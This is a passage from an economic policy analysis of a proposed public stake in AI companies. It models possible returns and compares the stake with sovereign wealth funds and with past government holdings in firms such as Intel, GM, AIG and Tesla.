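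Hill also writes that $800 billion of seed money could bring a net gain of $1.4 trillion to $2.5 trillion. If all the money stayed invested for ten years, that gain would require returns of 10.6% to 15.2% a year before inflation. The lower figure is close to the 10.1% a year that US shares have averaged over the past century, and the upper one is about five points above that average.

Shares fell in the autumn of 2026 too. The Nasdaq dropped 5.5% on 5 November, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and how much that spending would earn. If the whole $16 trillion group had fallen as far as the chip makers, the $800 billion stake would have lost $200 billion in two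 months.

Long-term returns may also be lower than they were in the past. Global shares have earned 3.5% a year after inflation since the start of 2000, according to UBS. Paul Marsh, an editor of the UBS yearbook, told Investment Officer that compounding would probably still work for today's savers, but more slowly.

### The case for high returns

The strongest argument for AI shares is that customers are already paying. In the internet boom, many companies listed with almost no sales, and investors valued them by counting visitors. A manager of private-company investments at Wellington told Fortune that AI customers are now "spending gigantic amounts of money". Investors in 1999 never saw revenue grow from $47 billion to $65 billion within a few months. If it kept growing at a similar rate for several years, even a $2 trillion price could prove low.

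Investors have also greatly underestimated companies they knew were growing. Google was worth $28 billion at the end of its first trading day in 2004 and is now worth more than $4 trillion, a gain of about 25% a year for 22 years, before dividends. Nvidia was worth only $600 million after its 1999 flotation.

Anthropic's size makes Google's growth harder to repeat. Google's multiple applied to Anthropic's $2.09 trillion would give about $300 trillion, far more than all the world's listed companies are worth today. Even great companies can also take a long time to reward shareholders. Ritter notes that Apple trailed the market for its first 22 years as a listed company.

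People who buy AI shares may also have a good reason to accept a lower return.

### AI shares as insurance against lost wages

Home insurance is a bad investment on average, since premiums also cover the insurer's costs and profit. People buy it anyway because it pays when they need money most. AI shares could work the same way for someone who lives on wages. If AI replaced many workers and the profits went to its makers, the shares would gain value as those workers lost their wages.

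*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models this idea formally. Andrew Chen, of the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification and preface, and AI agents wrote most of the rest. The model assumes a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce that takes income away from the typical household. When one occurs, total output rises by half but the household's share of it halves, so its spending falls by a quarter. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level, and those from other companies to 1.2 times.

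Households in the model dislike risk so much that they value a dollar arriving after the jump about three times as much as a dollar before it. So they bid up the shares that will pay then. With a 0.5% chance of a singularity each year, AI shares cost about 1.4 times as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. At 1% they cost twice as much, at 26.5 times dividends against 13.3 for other shares. The premium shrinks if a singularity might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to receive the dividends. With a 20% risk of extinction, the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.7.

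The high price also lowers the average return on AI shares. In the model, dividends and prices both grow 2% in an ordinary year. AI shares bought at 26.5 times dividends yield about 3.8%, so they return 5.8%, while other shares yield 7.7% and return 9.7%. Including the rare year when the jump comes raises the average for AI shares to about 8% at most, still below the nearly 10% for the rest. These levels depend on Chen's assumptions and are not forecasts, but the mechanism explains how expensive AI shares could be correctly priced and still earn less than the market.

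In Pástor and Veronesi's account, by contrast, widespread adoption makes people richer, so technology shares do well in good times and badly in bad times, and investors demand extra return for holding them. In Chen's model, AI makes the typical household poorer, so the shares do well when that household is doing badly, and it accepts a lower return. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether AI's success raises or lowers what ordinary people earn, and economists disagree about that.

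The insurance would be worth most to people who now have none. Hill notes that the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of all shares. Ordinary savers also can't invest in large parts of the AI industry, because founders and early investors hold them privately. Chen's model treats this as the main reason households can't insure themselves properly. A public stake in companies such as OpenAI would give every resident a small share of businesses they can't invest in themselves. In the model, government payments to displaced households make AI shares less valuable, since people who expect help need less insurance. A generous public scheme could therefore lower the price of the shares that fund it.

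A fund could sell its donated AI shares at their high price and buy a broad index, which on Chen's reasoning would earn more on average, but it would lose the insurance the AI shares provide. If the fund is meant to replace wages, keeping the shares makes sense despite the lower return, but selling is better if it is meant to pay for schools or pensions whatever happens to AI.

The shares would also be incomplete insurance against lost wages. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. If AI displaced a tenth of that, workers would lose about $1.2 trillion a year, more than the $800 billion stake. And if that happened, the shares would pay out only if the companies in the fund were the ones that profited. Chen notes that much of the capital that displaces workers may belong to companies that do not yet exist.

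### Three ten-year paths for the running example

The future value of the $800 billion stake is uncertain, so the remaining calculations use three rates of real return instead of a single forecast. They assume that the fund reinvests any dividends and pays nothing out.

| Real return a year | Stake after ten years | Value of the whole group | What the rate resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | $480 billion | $9.6 trillion | Between the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq in 2000–2009 |
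| 5% | $1.3 trillion | $26 trillion | The long-run US return, less the usual shortfall of the largest companies |
| 15% | $3.2 trillion | $65 trillion | Slightly better than the Nasdaq in 2010–2019 |

All amounts are in today's dollars. The group's value also assumes that the companies issue no new shares and pay no dividends.

The low case is not extreme. After inflation, the S&P 500 lost about 3.4% a year from the end of 1999 to the end of 2009, including dividends, and the Nasdaq lost about 8% a year, excluding dividends. The middle case starts from 6.6% and subtracts 1.6 points because companies entering the top ten have trailed the market by that much. It is the most reasonable case to plan on, although it relies on American stock returns, which have been unusually good by world standards.

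The nearest precedent for the high case is the decade after 2009, when the Nasdaq gained roughly 13% a year after inflation, before dividends. But the index began that decade at less than half its 2000 peak, while prices today are near a record.

If investors value the companies at 20 times annual profit, a 5% stake is worth one year's profit of the whole group. In the high case, the companies would therefore have to earn about $3.2 trillion a year, more than a quarter of what all US workers were paid in 2024. Some of that would come from customers abroad, but profits on that scale would probably mean that AI was doing a lot of work people now do for wages, so the stake would be most valuable when many people needed it.

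The low case could arise in two ways. AI might disappoint, in which case most people would keep their jobs and could do without the payments. Or AI might replace many workers while competition between AI companies kept prices and profits low. Households would then lose wages and own a stake worth 40% less than at the start.

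## Checking against what sovereign wealth funds have earned and paid

The middle path for the $800 billion stake assumes a real return of 5% a year. Norway's and Singapore's sovereign wealth funds have earned less than that over long periods, although with safer and more varied assets than a block of AI shares. They also hold far more per resident than the $800 billion stake would. Alaska's fund, which sends almost every resident a yearly cheque, holds about fifty times as much per resident as the stake would.

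### Norway

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. The government has been paying surplus oil and gas income into it since 1996. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) gives its value as $2.3 trillion. Norway has about 5.6 million people, so that is about $410,000 per person. The dollar figure depends on the exchange rate. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026) converts the quarter's loss at a rate that would make the fund worth nearly $2.5 trillion, or about $440,000 per person.

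Norway's sovereign wealth fund has earned 6.86% a year since the start of 1998, according to *The investments* (2026), the half-year report from Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the fund. Prices rose 2.18% a year over the same period, so the real return was 4.58% a year (1.0686 / 1.0218), or 4.51% after running costs.

The last ten years were better, at 6.24% a year after inflation and costs. The earlier years must therefore have averaged only about 3.6%, and a forecast based on the last decade would be much too high if returns fell back to that rate. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Press conference 12 August* (2026) raised this concern, announcing a speech on whether three decades of growth were "a historical exception, not the norm".

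About two-thirds of the fund's value in June came from investment returns. A quarter came from government deposits, minus withdrawals, and nearly all the rest came from a weaker krone. Those net deposits alone come to about $100,000 for every Norwegian.

Norwegians receive no cheque from the fund. The government spends part of the fund's value on public services, and the fund's return covers about a quarter of the national budget. In 2025 oil income was more than the budget needed, so the government added 327 billion kroner to the fund and took nothing out.

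### Alaska

Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to create the Alaska Permanent Fund, which now receives a quarter of the state's oil, gas and mining royalties. The first deposit, in February 1977, was $734,000 (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the fund, reported an audited value of $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026 (APFC, 2026). Alaska had 741,147 residents in 2024, so the fund holds about $124,000 per resident.

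APFC (2026) calculated in February that the Alaska Permanent Fund earned $114.5 billion in its first 49 years, paid out $51.4 billion and kept $63.1 billion. The fund was then worth $86.3 billion, so the state must have put in the other $23 billion, mostly from royalties. The state's contribution was about $31,000 per resident, 13 times what the running example would give each American.

Alaska's returns depend heavily on the years chosen. The fund earned 12.42% in the year to June 2026 but only 6.27% a year over the five years to July, according to APFC's *Committed to Alaskans*. US consumer prices rose roughly 4% a year over those five years, so the real return was about 2%, compared with the trustees' target of 5%. A year earlier, the five-year average was higher, at 9.73% before inflation, because it still included the strong recovery of 2020 and 2021. Alaska ranked first among 14 US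 sovereign wealth funds over both five and ten years to June 2025, according to APFC's *Alaska Permanent Fund Recognized as Top Long-Term Performer in Third-Party Review* (2026).

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend every year since 1982. The amounts below are not adjusted for inflation. Those up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, the 2025 amount from its *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025), and the 2026 amount from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount*.

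| Year ending in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | – | – | 1,000 | 386 | 331 | 404 | 556 | 708 | 827 | 873 |
| 1990s | 953 | 931 | 916 | 949 | 984 | 990 | 1,131 | 1,297 | 1,541 | 1,770 |
| 2000s | 1,964 | 1,850 | 1,541 | 1,108 | 920 | 846 | 1,107 | 1,654 | 2,069 | 1,305 |
| 2010s | 1,281 | 1,174 | 878 | 900 | 1,884 | 2,072 | 1,022 | 1,100 | 1,600 | 1,606 |
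| 2020s | 992 | 1,114 | 3,284 | 1,312 | 1,702 | 1,000 | 1,200 | | | |

Someone who received every Alaska Permanent Fund dividend has had about $55,000 in total, or a little over $1,200 a year. The highest payment was $3,284 in 2022, though the $1,964 paid in 2000 was worth about as much after inflation. Some recent payments include a one-off extra, such as the $298 of energy relief in the $1,702 paid in 2024, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *State announces $1,700 PFD*. The 2026 payment is a $1,000 dividend plus $200 from unexpectedly high oil revenue. The $1,000 paid in 2025 was the lowest dividend ever after inflation, according to Mark Sabbatini of the Juneau Independent.

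The dividend fell to that low while the fund was near its highest value. The legislature sets the dividend each year, and since 2018 the money it draws from the fund has paid for state services as well as dividends. In 2026 the House approved $992 million, enough for dividends of about $1,500, and the Senate cut this to $674 million, for dividends of $1,000, according to budget records from the Alaska Legislative Finance Division.

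APFC's *2026 Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) puts the total drawn for dividends and services since fiscal 2019 at $26.4 billion. Dividends made up roughly $8 billion of that, less than a third. In fiscal 2026 the draw was $3.8 billion, or more than $5,000 per resident, and the dividend was $1,000. Alaskans receive the rest indirectly, through schools, roads and the absence of a state income tax. A federal fund could also pay out only part of its draw as dividends, since S. 4825 would let Congress spend the money on services.

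People in Alaska have to apply and meet residency rules to receive the dividend, so not everyone gets it. In 2024 the state paid 624,489 people, or 84% of the population. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) puts the number for 2026 at nearly 600,000.

### Singapore and Kazakhstan

Singapore, which has no oil, built up its reserves from budget surpluses, foreign currency and borrowing. Two state-owned companies invest much of the money. GIC holds mainly foreign assets, and Temasek began in 1974 with the government's stakes in local companies.

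GIC (2026) reports that it earned 5.6% a year in US dollars over the 20 years to March 2026, or 3.4% after global inflation, which is its main measure of success. The real return for the 20 years to March 2025 was 3.8% a year. *Drop in GIC's Annualised Rolling 20-year Real Rate of Return* (Singapore Ministry of Finance, 2026) attributes the fall partly to GIC's more cautious investments in recent years. A fund holding only AI shares would take the opposite approach, with a better chance of high returns and a greater risk of large losses.

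Temasek (2026) reported a portfolio of S$518 billion and a return of 6.8% a year over 20 years, in Singapore dollars. Prices in Singapore rose a little over 2% a year during that time, so the real return was about 4.5% a year. The average since 1974 is 14% a year before inflation, according to the trade publication Caproasia, but it includes decades when Temasek was small and Singapore was growing from poor to rich.

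Singapore's government doesn't publish GIC's size. Caproasia estimates it at $1.2 trillion, which with Temasek's $401 billion makes about $1.6 trillion, or roughly $260,000 for each of the country's 6.1 million people. That overstates what the public owns outright, because some of GIC's money comes from government bonds that Singapore will have to repay. Neither company sends residents a yearly payment, but part of their expected return goes into the government's budget.

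Kazakhstan's National Fund is the closest match to the running example in wealth per person. It has collected oil revenue since 2000 and was worth about $60 billion at the start of 2024, or $3,000 for each of 20 million people. That year the government began crediting a share of the fund's investment income to children's accounts. The first deposit was about $100 for each of nearly seven million children, who can use the money for housing or education once they turn 18. The same sum divided among all residents would have been about $35 each.

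### Wealth per resident

A fund's total value gives little idea of how much it could pay each household. Dividing that value by the number of residents lets us compare a small state with a large country, and multiplying the result by any payout rate gives the payment per resident.

| Fund | Value | People | Value per person | Yearly return, before and after inflation | What residents receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
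| Norway | $2.3 trillion | 5.6 million | $410,000 | 6.9% and 4.5% since 1998 | Public services |
| Singapore (GIC and Temasek) | about $1.6 trillion | 6.1 million | $260,000 | GIC 5.6% and 3.4%, Temasek 6.8% and about 4.5%, over 20 years | Public services |
| Alaska | $91.9 billion | 741,000 | $124,000 | 6.3% and about 2% over five years | $1,200 in 2026, plus public services |
| Kazakhstan | about $60 billion | 20 million | $3,000 | – | About $100 per child at first, locked until 18 |
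| S. 4825, at its sponsor's valuation | $7 trillion | 340 million | $20,600 | – | About $1,030 at a 5% payout |
| Running example | $800 billion | 340 million | $2,350 | – | About $118 at a 5% payout |

The Sanders fund would be three times the size of Norway's but hold about a twentieth as much per person. It could match Alaska's cheque only if nearly everything it could afford to pay out went to households as cash, whereas Alaska's cheque costs less than 1% of the Alaskan fund's value a year.

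To match Alaska's $124,000 per person, a US fund would need about $42 trillion. The companies in the running example are worth $16 trillion together, so even if the government owned every share, the fund would hold only about $47,000 per resident. After ten years on the 15% growth path, the 5% stake would still be worth only $3.2 trillion, or $9,400 per person. On the 5% growth path, it would be worth about $3,800 per person.

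### Why these funds are imperfect models

Norway and Alaska turned an asset that was running out into one that could last. Their oil brought in money only as it was sold, so the governments had a steady stream of cash that they could invest in whatever they liked. Norway kept investing through good markets and bad, including the months after the 2008 crash, when shares were cheap. A public stake in AI companies would instead start as shares, all received at one moment's prices.

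These funds also spread their money widely. Norway's fund owns shares in almost 9,000 companies and has investments in 70 countries, according to AmCham Norway's *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund returns 5.8% amid AI optimism*. About a quarter of the fund is in bonds. Alaska keeps only about 35% of its fund in listed shares and puts the rest into bonds, private companies, property and other assets. As a result, a bad decade for one industry hurts these funds without ruining them, but this safer mix is also part of the reason their long-run returns are no higher than 3.4% to 4.5%.

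Norway already has a large stake in the AI boom through its sovereign wealth fund. Technology companies make up 32% of the fund's shares, or roughly $550 billion. That is more than two-thirds of the $800 billion in the running example, for a country of 5.6 million people. The fund acquired these shares by buying a little of almost every large company as oil money came in. If AI shares collapsed, Norway would still have the other three-quarters of the fund.

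All of that investment is outside Norway, so the fund's income comes from the rest of the world. A US fund that held shares in American companies would draw part of its value from shares that Americans already hold, including through their pensions.

Population matters even more than investment policy. Norway's whole fund, divided equally among Americans, would come to about $6,800 each. Alaska's would come to $270.

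In a good case, AI shares could earn a higher return than Norway's fund. Oil income eventually declines as the fields empty, while the profits of successful AI companies could keep rising for decades. The stake would also cost the Treasury little at the start, whereas Norway gave up public spending and tax cuts to save its oil money. But the AI fund would start with less per person, and the companies would have to grow enormously to make up for that.

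### If the government added money every year

Supporters can point out that Alaska's first deposit was worth less than $2 per resident at the time. A small fund can grow large with continued deposits, and Congress could add to a US fund every year from a tax on AI companies or from general revenue.

Matching the deposits into the older funds would be expensive. Alaska deposited $535 million of royalties in fiscal 2026, about $720 per resident. The same amount per American would cost $245 billion a year, more than half of what the federal corporate income tax raised in fiscal 2025. Norway deposited 327 billion kroner in 2025, about $6,100 per person. At that rate, the United States would have to deposit $2.1 trillion a year. Federal oil, gas and mining royalties bring in only around $15 billion a year, or about $45 per American.

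The value of a fund that receives the same real amount *D* every year, earns a real return *r* and pays nothing out is

**value after *n* years = starting value × (1 + r)ⁿ + D × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) ÷ r**

A fund that started with $800 billion, earned a 5% real return and received $245 billion each year would be worth $4.4 trillion after ten years, or about $12,900 per person. After 30 years it would be worth $19.7 trillion, or $58,000 per person, still less than half of what Alaska's fund holds per resident now. Reaching Alaska's level in 30 years would take about $580 billion a year, and more at a 4.5% return, Norway's long-run rate.

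Households would receive nothing while the fund builds up. Congress could instead send out the $245 billion a year directly, paying each person $720 a year from the start. After ten years of saving, a 5% payout from the fund would be about $645 a person, and the government could then spend the $245 billion a year as well. The better choice depends on how soon people need the money, and workers who lose their jobs to AI may not be able to wait ten years.

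The matching-share rule in S. 4825 would be a cheaper source of inflow because it requires no Treasury spending. It would have taken about $59 billion from Anthropic's November share sales, nearly a quarter of the $245 billion. But companies issue shares irregularly, mostly when prices are high.

General revenue is a harder source to rely on because the US government has no surplus to save. Norway pays into its fund only when its oil income exceeds what the budget uses, while the US government ran a deficit of about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025. Any deposit would come from higher taxes, lower spending or more borrowing. Borrowing to buy shares pays off only if the shares earn more than the interest. If the government borrowed at 2.5% and earned 5%, both after inflation, it would gain 2.5 cents a year on each dollar. To give every American $1,000 a year from that gain, it would have to borrow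 and invest $13.6 trillion, and it would owe the interest even in years when the shares fell.

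## Checking against government stakes in single companies and venture funds

Norway and Alaska spread their oil money over thousands of investments, whereas a fund of donated AI shares would hold stakes in a few companies. Governments have held concentrated stakes like these many times, usually to rescue a firm or build up an industry and seldom to make money for residents.

### Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 433.3 million new shares in Intel at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion. According to Intel, $5.7 billion of this came from CHIPS Act grants that had not yet been paid and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips. Intel had already won both awards, so the government received shares for money it had promised anyway. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the day Intel's board approved the deal, President Trump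 posted that the country had paid nothing for the shares, which he valued at about $11 billion.

The price then rose almost sevenfold and lost most of the gain within five months. The prices up to November are from *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). The two December prices are from *Intel Aktie* (2026), a German market commentary, and 东方财富网's *英特尔美股盘前跌超6%* (2026), a Chinese market report.

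| Date | Share price | Value of the stake | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, purchase | $20.47 | $8.9 billion | $26 |
| 22 June 2026, record close | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $180 |
| 6 November 2026, close | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $72 |
| 3 December 2026 | $63.06 | $27.3 billion | $80 |
| 4 December 2026, before trading | $59.26 | $25.7 billion | $76 |

In July the president told CNBC that the government had made $60 billion or $70 billion on Intel. Even at the June record the gain was only about $52 billion, and by 4 December it had fallen to $17 billion. The stake was still worth nearly three times its purchase price after 15 months, which is a very good result.

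No household has received any of this gain. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024 and the government still holds its shares, so the whole gain is unrealised. There is also no fund to pass it on to households. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a US sovereign wealth fund, but in June 2026 it still existed only on paper, according to the blogger betterthanrandom (2026) in *Wind of change*.

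Much of the fall came on one day, 30 October, when the shares lost more than a quarter of their value after Intel gave a weak forecast, according to Morningstar's *Semiconductor Stocks Fall as Intel Earnings Trigger Broad Tech Selloff* (2026). Phillips notes that Washington can hold the shares through such a swing because it doesn't rely on them to pay its bills, as a retired engineer living partly on Intel stock does. A public fund that had promised yearly payments would be in the engineer's position. If it had promised residents 5% of the stake's June value, it would have owed $3.1 billion, or $9 each, and by November that sum was 12.5% of the stake's value.

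In exchange for the shares, the government gave up its right to claw back an earlier $2.2 billion grant or share in the profits from it. It also took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. According to court documents that the magazine WIRED obtained, a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". In Intel's board minutes, the terms first proposed are described as unattractive. A shareholder is suing the board and the department, and a judge will hear the case on 10 December. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and got the grants released immediately.

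### The rescues of 2008 to 2014

Most earlier stakes have ended, so their results can be measured in cash. The American figures below come from the Treasury, the Energy Department and the Small Business Administration, and the British ones from the state-owned British Business Bank.

| Stake or programme | Money in | Money back | Years | Holdings that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank rescues (Capital Purchase Program) | $204.9 billion | about $226.7 billion | 2008 onwards, mostly repaid by 2012 | about 30 of 707 banks |
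| AIG | up to $182.3 billion | about $205 billion | 2008–2012 | – |
| General Motors | $49.5 billion | about $39 billion | 2008–2013 | – |
| Tesla loan | $465 million | all of it, with interest | 2010–2013 | – |
| Solyndra loan | $528 million | almost nothing | 2009–2011 | bankrupt |
| Yozma, Israel | $100 million | cost plus interest on eight of ten funds | 1993–1998 | – |
| US participating securities | several billion dollars | expected loss of about $2.7 billion | new commitments 1994–2004 | – |
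| UK Future Fund | £1.14 billion | still largely invested | since 2020 | about a fifth of 1,190 companies by 2024 |

In the bank rescues, the Treasury bought preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. It also received warrants, which are rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. If a bank recovered, its warrants became valuable. Goldman Sachs repaid the $10 billion it had received within eight months, then paid another $1.1 billion to cancel the warrants. Smaller banks got better terms. The Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the rescues, estimated in July 2009 that the first 11 banks to buy back their warrants had paid 66% of what they were worth.

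The bank programme earned a surplus of about $22 billion on $204.9 billion, even though the Treasury overpaid for its stakes. In February 2009 the same panel estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion, including some of the money for AIG, for assets worth about $176 billion. No private investor would have paid 44% more than the assets were worth. The Treasury got its money back because the banking system recovered, which the rescue helped bring about. Losses on banks that failed were relatively small, the largest being $2.3 billion on the business lender CIT Group.

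AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed vast amounts of mortgage debt, was the biggest single rescue. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80% of the company as a condition of a loan. The government later owned as much as 92% and sold its last shares in December 2012. Together the Treasury and the Federal Reserve gained almost $23 billion. About $5 billion of that gain was the Treasury's, which would have lost money on AIG without the shares that came with the Federal Reserve's loan.

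By contrast, the Treasury lost about $10.5 billion on General Motors. After GM had repaid its loans and some preferred shares, the Treasury still had to recover about $40 billion from 912 million ordinary shares, or about $44 a share. It sold the first large block at $33 a share when GM returned to the stock market in November 2010, and sold its last shares in December 2013. To prevent the collapse of a large employer, the Treasury had put in more than GM was worth. It did better with Ally, the car-finance company that had once belonged to GM, getting back $19.6 billion on $17.2 billion by the end of 2014.

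### Tesla and Solyndra

In 2009 and 2010 the Energy Department supported two young companies with loans under different programmes. It guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a maker of solar panels, which drew $528 million and went bankrupt in September 2011. Tesla borrowed $465 million to build electric cars and repaid it in May 2013, nine years early.

The department held warrants to buy about 3.09 million Tesla shares at $7.54 each. It could use them only from December 2018, and only in proportion to the loan still outstanding, so Tesla's early repayment cancelled them. Tesla's shares traded at about $87 on the day it repaid, which made the warrants worth roughly $245 million on paper, less than half the loss on Solyndra. By the end of 2014, at $222 a share, they would have been worth about $660 million, more than the Solyndra loss.

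By the end of 2021, after a share split, the same warrants would have covered 15.5 million shares worth about $16 billion. The government could not have collected all of that, because Tesla would have repaid part of the loan by then under the normal schedule. A tenth of it would still have covered the government's loss on Solyndra three times.

The department designed the warrants to encourage early repayment, and they worked, which should satisfy a lender that wants only its money back. But a lender can earn only interest, while it can lose the whole loan. A lender that earns three percentage points more than its own borrowing costs needs a year's margin on $17.6 billion of good loans to make up for the loss on Solyndra.

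Losses across the whole loan portfolio were modest. In a 2015 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted five defaults costing $807 million. It expected the loans to have a net cost of $2.2 billion, because the government had charged many borrowers less than the risk warranted. The Energy Department said in 2014 that its losses were a little over 2% of what it had committed. Most commercial lenders to new technology companies would consider that low.

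### Venture programmes

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies, expecting that many will fail and that a few large successes will cover the losses. Governments that want more venture investment have usually put public money alongside private money, and how they divided the profits has mattered as much as the choice of companies.

Israel's first attempt, a 1992 programme called Inbal, insured investors against most of their losses and attracted little interest. Yozma followed in 1993 with $100 million. It put $80 million into ten funds and required private investors, including an experienced foreign one, to supply the other 60% of each fund's capital. The remaining $20 million went directly into companies. Yozma rewarded success rather than insuring losses, by giving the private investors five years to buy out the government's share of a fund at cost plus interest.

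Suppose a $20 million fund tripled in value over those five years. The government's 40% would be worth $24 million, but the private investors could buy it for about $11.2 million, including 7% annual interest. They would end up with about four times their money instead of three, and the government would give up almost $13 million. Investors in eight of the ten funds used the option. Israel got what it aimed for, a lasting venture capital industry and the tax revenue from it, but the public kept almost none of the gains on the shares.

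The US participating securities programme, which backed private funds known as small business investment companies, left the government with much of the risk but little of the profit. The Small Business Administration, a federal agency, could supply up to two-thirds of a fund's money in return for roughly a tenth of the profits. In a $30 million fund, the agency might put in $20 million and private investors $10 million. If the fund doubled, the agency would gain $3 million and the private investors $27 million. If it halved, and private investors bore losses first, they would lose their $10 million and the agency would lose $5 million. Across the two funds, the agency would lose $2 million and the private investors would gain $17 million. These figures leave out interest, which the agency mostly passed on to the lenders who had supplied its share.

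Many of these funds invested around the peak of the internet boom, which made the losses worse. By 2005 the agency expected to lose about $2.7 billion and had already stopped making new commitments.

The British government's Future Fund came closer to buying the whole market. From May 2020 to January 2021, it lent between £125,000 and £5 million to any eligible company that could find private investors to match the loan, without judging the company's prospects. A loan usually turned into shares when the company next raised money, at a price at least 20% below what other investors paid. The state became a shareholder in hundreds of start-ups and in Bolton Wanderers, a football club. If a fifth of the money is lost, the rest has to grow by 25% to break even. Whether it does will depend on a few large winners, and it can take a decade or more to learn which private companies those are.

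### Pension funds that already own Anthropic

Some public workers could profit from AI shares without any new law. In *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, Hornstein reports that some of the biggest US public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic well before any sovereign wealth fund exists. North Carolina's investment in Anthropic could benefit its state workers and retirees, according to WWAY's *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees* (2026).

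The Danish pension fund PKA, whose 370,000 members include nurses and midwives, gives a better idea of the size of such gains. B.T.'s *Anthropics børsdebut udløser milliardgevinst til pensionskasse* (2026) reports that PKA first invested a few million kroner two or three years ago and gradually added more, for a total of between 100 million and 1 billion kroner. At the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, the holding was worth over 2 billion kroner more than PKA had paid, so the investment had at least tripled in value.

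That comes to about 5,400 kroner per member, or roughly $850, and is only 0.4% of the 500 billion kroner that PKA manages. A pension fund limits how much any one company can affect its members, so even a very successful investment adds little to a pension. Newspapers also report the winners, but funds that back private technology companies hold many others that did not succeed, and those losses have to be subtracted from the gains on Anthropic.

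Many American pension plans invest in private companies through venture capital funds, whose managers commonly keep 20% of the profits. If a fund's $100 million stake in a company grew to $2 billion, its investors would receive $1.52 billion of the $1.9 billion profit. A pension plan that had supplied 5% of the fund's money would gain $76 million, less than 0.1% of a $100 billion portfolio.

Retirees would not necessarily receive that money. Most state plans pay a pension based on salary and years of service, so a good investment mainly reduces what taxpayers and staff contribute later. Retirees gain if legislators decide to raise pensions. People with a 401(k), a workplace savings account, receive the investment return themselves. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects index funds and 401(k) plans to own Anthropic over time, but these savers will pay the market price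 and will have missed the earlier growth that PKA gained from.

### Do governments pick badly?

Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School, in *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009), describes many public venture programmes that failed because officials ignored the market or chose companies for political reasons. Solyndra is the usual American example. In the figures above, though, the worst American results came from paying too much, as with GM, or from a poor division of profits, as with the participating securities, where private managers chose the companies.

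Large-scale evidence also suggests that public money does best when private investors share the decision. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared about 28,800 companies around the world. Those with both government and private venture investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and were more often sold successfully or listed on a stock market. Government backing alone did no better than private backing. Some of the difference may be because private investors invite public funds into companies that are already doing well, so the result doesn't prove that public money helped.

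The Intel stake is weak evidence for or against the government's skill at picking investments. The government chose Intel for national security reasons, and the shares rose with demand for AI hardware. Intel's lawyer had also told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. A government that regulates an industry and buys from it can raise the value of its own holdings, partly at the expense of competitors.

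If stakes were donated, the companies themselves, rather than officials, would in effect decide which ones the public held. Firms that want contracts or lighter regulation have the most reason to offer shares, and they may not have the best prospects. A rule that covered every large developer, as S. 4825 does, would avoid that bias but lead to a legal fight over compulsion. The bank rescues suggest that holding many companies helps, since the failure of about 30 banks barely reduced the total. But those banks had public support and most recovered together, whereas AI companies that invest in each other could all fall together.

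### Do governments give away the upside?

The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that taxpayers fund the risky early stages of innovation and private owners collect the rewards. Tesla and Yozma fit that description because both governments got their money back but had agreed in advance to give up most of the gain if the company or fund did well. AIG was different because the Federal Reserve took ordinary shares that the company had no cheap way to buy back.

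This matters more for donated AI shares than the danger of picking badly, because the stake's value lies entirely in the upside. A donation agreement could contain a harmless-looking clause that let companies buy the shares back at their original value plus 5% a year, after inflation. On the 15% growth path, the $800 billion stake in the running example would be worth $3.2 trillion after ten years, but the companies could buy it for $1.3 trillion, so the public would lose $1.9 trillion of the gain. On the −5% path, the companies would not buy, and the public would bear the full loss, with shares worth $480 billion.

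To keep the upside, a government also has to hold its stake long enough, and the right holding period has varied from case to case. Most of the rise in Tesla's shares came more than six years after the company repaid its loan. The government's Intel stake would have paid far more if sold in June than in December. Singapore's GIC plans to keep its Anthropic shares after the flotation, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). GIC can wait because Anthropic is a small part of its large portfolio and no resident expects a payment from the stake.

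A free stake increases the government's recorded profit, but not the cash it receives from selling the shares. If GM had donated its shares, the Treasury would have recorded all the proceeds as profit, but the sales would have raised the same amount. Payments to households likewise depend on what the shares are worth, not on what the Treasury paid for them.

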